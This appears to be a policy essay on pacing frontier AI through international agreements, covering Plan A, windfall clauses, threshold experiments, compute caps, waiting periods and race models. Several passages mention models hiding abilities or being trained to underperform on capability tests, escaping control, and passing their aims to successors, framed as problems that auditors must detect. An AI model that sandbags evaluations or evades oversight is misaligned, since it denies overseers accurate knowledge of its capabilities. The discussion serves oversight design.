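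The lead matters more the sooner the race is decided. A seven-month lead could be nearly decisive if AI takes over its own development next year. If that is ten years away, a new method, a war over Taiwan or a change in the supply of chips could easily put the other side ahead. So a government that expects powerful AI soon has more reason to want an agreement but is less uncertain about who would win without one. The veil argument, which depends on that uncertainty, fits the leading American companies better because the gaps between them are smaller.

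Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, is the most detailed recent proposal for a deal between the United States and China. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, an American president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. The two governments take control of the supply of AI chips, move nearly all existing chips to data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared limit on capabilities, pausing at roughly the level of top human experts. China shares many American worries about AI and is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

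That explains why the laggard would sign. As the payoff example suggests, it is harder to explain why the leader would. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan, acknowledges that the scenario assumes a wise and foresighted America, and that only the other countries have to behave believably.

Friedman's central argument in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that two states can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should keep the technological lead, who sets the limits and who gets access to research. In Plan A, China gets American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping its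 promises, but they can't make a state want the deal. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others also control parts of the supply chain and would bargain for their own share.

The plan's supporters answer that powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. In the payoff example, if a controlled slowdown were worth 60 to each side instead of 30, a country certain to lead would accept it at any risk above 20%. Both countries can become richer, but only one can be militarily superior, so this answer works only for wealth. A government may also refuse a deal that makes it richer if it expects its rival to gain too and later use those gains against it. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem, since the rival can't convincingly promise not to exploit its new strength.

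Friedman is right that the plan needed an explanation of why the leader would agree, but acceptable terms may still exist. Many deals are possible between a tie and a decisive American advantage. For example, the two countries could slow down together while the United States kept roughly its present lead. That lead would give it less power over China at a slow pace than in a race. Whether either government would accept such terms depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks the alternative is. The payoff example leaves nothing to bargain over at a risk of 5%, but a great deal at 30%.

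Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities, and concessions that either side can reverse. Fearon's model gives this approach some support, because states have less reason to hold out over a deal that won't last long. But the states would have to negotiate again once they knew more about who was winning.

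### Sharing the winnings

Rivals can also make it matter less who wins. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing, and companies that sign have less reason to cut corners to come first.

Sharing the prize with the loser would have a similar effect. In the payoff example, a developer certain of winning refuses to stop unless the risk is above 35%. If the developers had already agreed that the winner would hand over 30 of its 100, this threshold would fall to about 24%. If they had agreed to split the prize equally, it would be 13%, the same as for a developer with an even chance of winning. An agreement to share therefore partly replaces the veil, even after everyone knows who is ahead.

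*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the donation version of the clause to the 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the paper's typical case, two companies compete and each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. Without a clause, the formula gives a disaster risk of about 23%. If both companies pledge their entire windfall, neither has any reason to cut corners on safety, and the risk falls to zero.

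Each company gains from this full pledge if it values donated profits at least 58% as much as profits it keeps, which is a lot to ask of a company with shareholders. But the requirement falls as the race becomes more dangerous. If each company regards losing as no better than a disaster, the risk without a clause is about 42%, and each company needs to value donated profits only 29% as much as profits it keeps.

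Bova and colleagues compared early clauses, which companies sign before they know their positions, with late ones, which they sign when everyone's capabilities are public. Late clauses were often easier to agree on, even though the veil of uncertainty is supposed to help companies agree early. An early clause has to work even if the companies turn out to be evenly matched, which is when they cut the most corners, so guaranteeing full safety requires them to pledge everything. Once they know the gap between them, they can pledge only as much as safety requires.

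Suppose the leader's advantage is large enough that, without a windfall clause, it would choose a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40% chance of disaster. If it values donations 60% as much as kept profits, pledging about 53% of the windfall is enough to make it choose full safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to about 0.79. In this model, a leader that is only slightly ahead runs a serious risk of disaster by rushing, so it will give up part of the windfall to be able to slow down.

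Bova and colleagues conclude that early pledges are credible because companies would rarely want to leave once they learn their positions. This seems too strong, because a leader that is far enough ahead will choose full safety anyway, and the pledge then costs it money without any benefit. In the typical case, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the leader is that far ahead about 56% of the time. Such a leader would want to leave, although by then the pledge would no longer be needed for safety.

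Companies might also hesitate to sign first. The clause could take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that nobody gives up profits while a rival keeps its own. Making sure the winner pays is harder, because a company rich enough to owe a windfall might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Rivals could reduce this risk by exchanging shares now, while each still thinks the swap is fair, so that the loser would already own part of the winner. Competition authorities might object, and governments have nothing like shares to exchange for a military lead.

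## Choosing a stopping point when the danger threshold is unknown

Rivals who have settled how to share the gains still have to decide where to stop. If they knew the danger threshold, they would stop just below it. Since they don't, each further level of capability brings some benefit and some chance of disaster.

Suppose capability runs from 0, where everyone is today, to 10, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in between. Each level gained is worth 10. Crossing the threshold wipes out all those gains and costs a further L. Stopping at level s then has an expected value of

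(1 − s/10) × 10s − (s/10) × L

and this is highest at

s = 5 − L/20

If L is 40, the best stopping point is level 3. If L is 80, it is level 1, and if L is 100 or more, it is best not to move at all.

Suppose developers have reached level 3 safely and hold gains worth 30. With seven levels left, the next one carries a one in seven risk of crossing the threshold. If L is 40, they would lose 70 in total by crossing it, so the expected loss from the next step is 10, the same as the gain from another level. Any step after that has an expected loss greater than its gain. Like the users of Diekert's reservoir, the developers have no reason to go further just because they arrived safely.

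Level 3 is well below the threshold's average position of 5, but the developers still run a 30% chance of disaster on the way there. They accept it only because a loss of 40 is no worse than giving up four levels of progress. An L of 100 equals the value of the whole climb from 0 to 10. So people should want to stop now if they think that the threshold could be just ahead and that a catastrophe would be at least as bad as the best outcome would be good.

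Both beliefs matter. If everyone were sure that the first four levels were harmless, even someone with an L of 100 would go to level 4 and stop there.

### When two parties want different levels

Suppose A and B agree about where the threshold might be and disagree only about L, the loss from crossing it. A puts L at 40 and wants to stop at level 3, while B puts it at 80 and wants to stop at level 1. Suppose also that without a deal, they would race each other to level 5.

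| Level where both stop | Worth to A | Worth to B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| 5 (no deal) | 5 | −15 | −10 |

Any level between 1 and 5 is better than no deal for at least one of A and B and worse for neither. Both prefer level 3 to anything higher, so they disagree only about where to stop between 1 and 3. Moving from 3 to 2 would leave A worse off by 1 and B better off by 3, so B can offer A something in return, such as a larger share of the computing power that the agreement allows. Moving from 2 to 1 would leave A worse off by 3 and B better off by only 1, so B would not gain enough to compensate A.

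People who would stop immediately also have a reason to compromise. With an L of 100, stopping at level 2 is worth −4, which is worse than stopping today but far better than the −25 they expect from a race to level 5. They can sign a deal that allows some development without changing their view of the danger, if they believe the alternative is the race and not a stricter deal.

### Why an unknown threshold weakens cooperation

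Choosing a stopping point is easier than keeping to it. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, concluded that fear of a catastrophe can hold a treaty together without any other penalty for breaking it, if everyone knows where the threshold is and the catastrophe is bad enough.

In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together cut emissions by 600 units, or 30 each, to avoid a catastrophe. A country that cuts only 1 unit instead of 30 gains 420.5, before counting the catastrophe. But if the other 19 cut exactly 30 each, its shortfall takes everyone over the threshold. If the catastrophe would cost it more than 420.5, it will do its share as long as it expects the others to do theirs. A treaty then only has to assure each country that the others will do their share. If the catastrophe would cost each country between 50 and 420.5, avoiding it is still worthwhile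 for the group, but each country would rather leave the cuts to others.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies has a similar effect. One country's shortfall then makes the catastrophe only a little more likely, rather than certain, so the country may decide that the saving is worth the risk. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less, because countries can plan for the average.

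Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in a game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost money. Before deciding what to give, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

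In one version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the others, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200, or both, after the students had contributed. Ten groups played each version.

Groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips avoided the loss 18 times out of 20, whether or not they knew in advance how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, one person gave far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen gave too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. Students who were uncertain only about the threshold proposed higher targets than those who knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, averaging 166 chips against 152. But their groups gave an average of only 77 chips, against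 151. About 82% of these students gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of those who knew both.

The students' choices made sense. When the threshold is 150 and nine others give 15 chips each, a player who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, but spends €1. The ten players together gain €2, so the group would do best if everyone gave all 20 chips, but each member would do better by holding some back.

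The same calculation shows how narrow the uncertainty must be to restore cooperation. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, another chip lowers the risk by 1/w. A player will buy it if 15/w + 0.05 is at least 1, so w must be no more than about 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested five ranges with 500 students.

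| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was 20 chips wide, no group escaped. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 therefore barely helped the groups, because they were still on the wrong side of the dividing line.

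A warning partway through a game may help players a little less than one they have from the start. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute over ten rounds towards a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and others between $84 and $156. The narrower warning led to more cooperation, though not reliably, and the wider one didn't.

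### What a precise stopping point can and cannot replace

Rivals can agree on an exact stopping point even if they don't know where the threshold is. But in the experiments, naming an exact target wasn't enough. Groups facing a threshold between 100 and 200 could aim for 200, which would have made them safe, and about a third of the players proposed it. Even with that target, a player who gave less kept the money they held back and added only slightly to the risk.

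The same temptation arises in the stopping-point example. Two developers have agreed to stop at level 3, and both put the loss L at 40. Suppose a developer that reached level 4 without the other would gain an extra 20 for being ahead. If both knew that the threshold was at 3.5, they would be sure to lose 40 by continuing, so neither would. If they know only that it is somewhere above 3, a developer that continues to level 4 can expect about 46, compared with 30 if it stops at level 3.

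An agreed level works like a known threshold only if crossing it brings a definite penalty. In the students' game, a fine of a little over €0.80 for each expensive chip a student withheld would have made it worthwhile to give all 20, provided the others did too. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties to an AI agreement could cut off a violator's supply of computer chips. Outsiders would also need to be able to see when a party crosses the limit, because an unclear limit would bring back much of the uncertainty the agreement was supposed to remove.

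Students playing once for a few euros are a rough guide to how governments would behave. A few states that watch each other for years have more ways to build trust than ten strangers in a laboratory. But one AI developer's restraint cannot undo a rival's decision to cross the threshold, whereas a generous player in the laboratory could make up for someone else's shortfall.

### What an agreement could measure

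Nobody can measure the danger directly, so negotiators have to pick a proxy they can measure and hope that it tracks the danger. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that people call for pacing without knowing what it would mean in practice, and expects governments to adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one. The main proxies fail in different ways.

| What the agreement limits | Who could check | Why it might act too late | Why it might act too early |
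|---|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | Outside testers with access to unreleased models | Tests miss an ability, or a model hides it | A model does well on tests but not at the real task |
| Estimated risk | Independent assessors inside the companies | Assessors overlook a danger or give in to pressure | Nobody can prove that a harmless model is safe |
| Computation in a training run | Inspectors who monitor chips | Better methods get more from the same computation | Large models may be harmless |
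| Share of computing power for AI research | Auditors of companies' usage records | Research gets more efficient, or the total grows | The cap applies even when research is safe |
| Use of new models in AI research | Auditors who can see what models are doing | Slightly older models are nearly as good | Safe new models also have to wait |

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what people fear. Karnofsky's if-then commitments depend on them, and in 2024 he used the word "tripwires" for the capabilities that should trigger stronger safeguards. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a broader measure that combines many tests into one score, something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept private so that companies can't prepare for them. A company could still train its models to underperform on the tests. Auditors might catch this by giving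 a model extra training in AI research to bring out hidden abilities. They might also have AI systems search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

A test also needs to give the parties enough time to stop. Suppose they want to stop at level 3 and capability rises by half a level a month. If they take 15 weeks to confirm a result and act on it, as long as it took for a detailed outside account of the Hugging Face incident to appear, capability will rise by about 1.7 levels in the meantime, so the trigger has to be at about level 1.3. If AI has started to speed up its own development and progress is three times as fast, capability will rise by more than five levels, and no trigger above zero would be low enough. Karnofsky wanted a buffer for this reason, but its right size depends on how fast progress will be when capability reaches the trigger.

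**Risk thresholds** would limit the danger itself. The AI Futures Project describes a system in which several independent groups, with the same access as employees, estimate the risk from a company's plans over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep the average below a maximum. This would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

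The AI Futures Project's example of a maximum is about 1% existential risk per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined chance of disaster would be about 42%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose 1% to illustrate what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, assuming that racing at full speed would carry a 75% risk. Because the figure reflects what one country can manage alone, negotiators who could slow both countries down should aim much lower.

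**Caps on training compute** limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inspectors can work out that number from how many chips are used, how fast they are and how long they run, without judging whether the model is dangerous. But researchers keep finding ways to make better models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap allows more capable models each year.

**Caps on research compute** limit all the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, including for experiments and generating training data. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every job on its chips, classify it by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly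 estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year.

Capabilities work is hard to define, since much safety research also makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested instead requiring companies to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. A company that disguised capabilities work as safety work would then be funding discoveries that its rivals could use.

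A company might also cheat. In a fuller online version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that a determined company could evade their basic auditing method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that is 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%. Growth is another problem. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by about three-quarters, but if a company's total computing power doubled every year, its research compute would be back to its original size in about two years.

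### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

A waiting period would let a company finish a new model but not use it immediately to build better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes it as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. He regards self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it.

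Amodei draws the line between them with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an expert agency could lengthen. The wait would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. He calls it "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparable process in AI is self-improvement, which is already being reported. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

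The wait would give outsiders time to examine a model before it could influence its successor, and would delay any attempt by the model to pass on its aims. The rule might also appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. If they are right, a model from two months ago will be almost as good as the latest one, so companies will lose little by following the rule. But if AI does start to improve itself rapidly, the same wait will hold back much more progress, so the rule will slow development most when it is most dangerous.

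The AI Futures Project has estimated how much this would delay AI progress. Lifland reports that a 60 to 90 day wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

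Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. By these figures, a waiting period would add much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. These estimates come from the same model as the earlier ones, so they don't independently confirm them.

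A longer wait would do more. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months in August 2026. With a wait that long, a company would have to do its research with models well behind the ones it sells.

### Blocking dangerous models or capping research

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both favor waiting periods, but they disagree about what else should slow development. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and outside evaluators to check those assessments. He also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. According to Lifland, Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, while the AI Futures Project prefers to cap research compute.

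Blocking is attractive because it responds to the danger. A company that solves its safety problems can continue, while a cap restrains careful and careless companies equally. In August, the AI Futures Project itself called a well-run system of risk limits its best guess at the ideal. It also pointed out that a constant cap on research compute adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when the risks are higher and more capable models can help with safety research.

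By November, the group was arguing that companies and governments couldn't yet run such a system well. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule that before deploying a model, a company must convince auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape control. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous models would probably be deployed with official approval. A government could also use such judgements to favour some companies over others.

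Westover thinks the rule would be too slow even if the auditors were always right. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before the edge, however good the map, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company can also create danger without deploying anything if a rival steals its methods. Slowing down now is also more believable than promising to stop later, because others can see what the company is giving up.

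The essay concedes that a strict auditor could also hold models back for too long, which might let an adversary build powerful AI first. The same objection applies to a cap that is too tight.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt about caps. In Gan's model, a company can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. With the same limit on the services customers lose, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. This suggests that moving computing power into safety research could matter more than slowing capabilities research. But the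 model assumes that more computing power for safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger, which is much of what people calling for caps doubt.

Within one country, the two approaches can work together. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap would slow research immediately, and a waiting period would have more effect later.

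The case for limiting something countable is stronger between rival states. Congress could give an American agency the final decision on whether a model is safe, but no agency has that authority over both the United States and China. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to have trouble even agreeing on auditors. If China's assessors called an American model dangerous, American officials would wonder whether the assessors believed it or wanted to slow a competitor. A dispute over how many chips a data centre is running is easier to settle because inspectors can go and check. But a chip count is a cruder measure, so the parties must set the limit further below the level they fear.

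### A low limit now or a pause later

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts with a low limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. The ban would cover new models comparable in scale to some already in use in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

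Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better algorithms will allow a run of 10²⁴ operations to produce a more capable model. Waiting for a trigger would make the treaty harder to enforce. Chips could spread to more places, the supply chain could become less concentrated, and AI could begin to improve itself quickly. Any of these could happen before governments had built the inspection system that a sudden stop would need.

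The treaty would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At a rough estimate, 16 H100s running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic would take two years to complete 10²⁴ operations, the banned level. They could reach 10²², where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week. So a hidden group of that size could do a small unapproved run, but would struggle to reach the banned level before someone noticed.

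Because better algorithms would gradually weaken a compute limit, the draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. This is harder to verify than the compute limit, because inspectors can count chips but would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect restricted research. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would give up some of AI's benefits and America's technological lead, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In the opening calculation, they would put L well above 100 and wouldn't rule out a nearby threshold, so they would stop at once.

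Plan A would let capabilities rise much further, to about the level of top human experts, before pausing. Its supporters want to spend the most time at the level where AI is most useful for learning how to make its successors safe. This makes sense if AI at that level is probably still below the danger threshold, or if inspectors could detect danger before anyone reached the threshold.

MIRI's draft would stop development well before that, because it is meant to prevent AI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues fear that such systems could produce superintelligence within months or a few years, which would leave little time to stop at the next level. Plan A would have to rely on its inspectors and its control of chips to prevent this. It therefore requires much more confidence in these controls than the MIRI draft does, but it would allow much more capable AI to help with safety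 research.

All members of the AI Futures Project would slow development aggressively before the level where Plan A pauses, once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts place that milestone between 2027 and 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow development this much today. The AI Futures Project warns that if governments wait for the milestone, developers may pass more dangerous ones before everyone agrees that it has arrived. Lifland would accept either Plan A or the MIRI treaty as the outcome of negotiations, although they stop at very different levels, because he considers both much better than a race.

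## Whether the parties stop when the trigger is reached

Agreeing in advance makes it easier to sign but leaves the harder decision, whether to stop, for later. By the time a model reaches the trigger, its developer has paid for it and has a good idea how far behind its rivals are. One more training run might give the developer a lead they can't close. A developer that had an even chance of winning when it signed may now be almost sure to win, so continuing could be worth more to it than ever. When they sign, the parties therefore need to work out what each will want to do when the trigger is reached, and whether the agreement can change that.

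### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race). Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a full race. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety work can handle. Above that level, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per year of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The hazard grows or stays the same as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety work.

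Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both keep level with safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) a year in growth, and it pays at least as well as racing if it avoids a hazard at least that large:

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

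The effective hazard is the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real, rising risk. Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. Profits then grow by 4% a year in a race and 2% a year under pacing, so pacing is better for both firms if the effective hazard is at least 2% a year.

A firm whose rival will race regardless faces a different calculation. The rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down, so slowing costs it the full (1 − g)α, or 5% a year. A leader will accept that cost only if the hazard is higher still. This gives three regions:

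| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing, because a leader would slow down even against a rival that never did |

An agreement is most useful in the middle region. Both firms would rather slow down together than race, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. The agreement mainly needs to convince each firm that the other will slow down. At a hazard of 1%, that reassurance isn't enough, because both firms prefer to race.

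The longer the parties wait to stop, the less attractive stopping becomes. Suppose the hazard is 3% a year anywhere above the safe level, and firms discount future profits at 8% a year. Two tied firms that had passed the safe level would pause for up to about 3.4 years while safety work caught up. If it needed longer, they would race on, because pausing would mean losing years of growth while their existing models stayed dangerous. So if negotiators set the trigger too high, neither party may want to stop when they reach it, even though both would have stopped earlier.

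Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can hide their internal models until release. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. With the figures above, pacing can continue if the delay between building a model and revealing it is no more than about 6.3 years. If the hazard is 2.1%, just above the cutoff, the limit is only about seven months. AI firms grow much faster than the firms in this example. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would be about seven and a half months and three weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow internal research, which would shorten the delay.

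### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to launching artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes everything. Let V be the prize, I the cost of launching, π the chance that the system is safe, and D what a catastrophe would cost each player. Launching first is worth

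πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the rival launch is worth

−(1 − π)D

A player suffers the same loss from the catastrophe either way, so the loss cancels out when the player compares the two cases. The player launches whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 30, I is 8, π is 80% and D is 200. Launching is worth −24 and letting the other player launch is worth −40, so each player wants to launch first, although both would get zero if nobody launched. Tan calls the range of prizes at which players launch at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these values of I, π and D, it runs from 10 to 60. If D rises to 1,000, the region extends to 260, because a worse catastrophe raises the prize players need to break even but doesn't change whether they launch.

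This result depends on each player being certain that its rival will launch if it doesn't. Let q be the chance that the rival launches, and suppose that both get zero if neither launches. Waiting is worth −40q, so a player launches only if q is above 60%. If D is 1,000, launching is worth −184 and waiting −200q, so the player launches only if q is above 92%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a launch once there is a reasonable chance that the rival will hold back.

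Tan notes that a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon allows for stable cooperation when the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model covers the period before a race begins, while Tan's starts with the race under way. An early agreement can avoid Tan's result only if it keeps each party's restraint believable until the trigger is reached.

### When a state would stop by itself

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that stopping can be in a state's own interest if losing control would be bad enough. In their model, two states compete for superintelligence, and a safe victory has a payoff of 1. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes no such risk.

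When two evenly matched states compete, the winner takes everything and the technology is moderately uncertain, the formulas give two cutoffs. If a catastrophe would be less than about 0.76 times as bad for each state as winning would be good, both race. Between 0.76 and 2.2 times, each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 2.2 times, each will pause whatever the other does. A government that thought human extinction was more than about twice as bad as victory was good would therefore stop even if its rival did not.

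If one state is ahead, the laggard may be the one that refuses to stop. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both states act alike. The leader will pause if the cost is above about 0.27, even if the laggard races. But the laggard will join a pause only if the cost is above 1.8, because racing is its best chance of catching up.

"Pausing" in this model is milder than an agreed halt, because states that pause can still win, and without risk. So the leader in the example keeps its 80% chance of the prize. It would give up much more if both states had to stay at a fixed capability level. Roussel and colleagues therefore make a better case for careful development than for stopping at a trigger.

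In all three models, the catastrophe harms everybody. The models differ on whether one party can make it less likely by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can, because the hazard depends on the most capable firm. In the evenly matched case from Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%, because it might still win. In Tan's model, a player can't lower the risk, because the rival launches an equally dangerous system anyway.

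Which assumption fits best depends on how far apart the rivals are. If the leading company is a year ahead, its pause does delay the most dangerous model. If three competitors are a few weeks behind the leader, its pause delays that model by only a few weeks, and Tan's assumption is nearly right. The leading American companies are much closer to the second case, so they need a joint commitment more than a company with a long lead would.

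### When the parties disagree about the hazard

These models treat as known the quantities that real rivals argue about most. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know the hazard and how fast safety work will advance. Tan's basic model gives both players the same estimate of π. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers and treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact, leaving differing beliefs to future work.

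Suppose the two firms in the first model disagree about the hazard, with A putting it at 3% a year and B at 1%. Measured in years of current profit, pacing is worth 16.7 to each firm, while A thinks racing is worth 14.3 and B thinks it is worth 20. A could threaten to race if B does, but this wouldn't deter B, because B prefers a race to pacing. A also couldn't pay B enough to slow down, since A would gain only 2.4 from pacing and B would lose 3.3. If B's estimate were 1.5%, B would lose only 1.5 and they could make a deal, although B might pretend to be less worried than it was to get a larger payment.

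An agreed trigger may help, depending on why B's estimate of the risk is low. B may doubt that any model will soon be able to run its own research. If one does, B should become more worried, so it has good reason to promise now that it would stop. But if B expects such models soon and is confident that it can control them, it will learn nothing new when the trigger is reached and will want to continue. Negotiators should therefore ask each party what it would believe if a model reached the trigger.

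### Stopping only while rivals stop

A party can promise to stop for as long as its rivals do. This protects it from losing the race by stopping alone, and gives its rivals a reason to stop too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat that any departure will start a permanent race can keep both firms pacing indefinitely, provided that each prefers pacing to racing and the hazard is low enough to make the threat believable.

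*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to two countries that stop advancing capabilities but continue safety research. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. If one advances in secret and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the second catches the first in time and resumes advancing capabilities, both get 1.0.

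A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a government that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or recklessness, would still have a 68% chance of going undetected. For a catastrophic risk, the parties would probably want a much higher chance of detection than is needed to remove the incentive to cheat.

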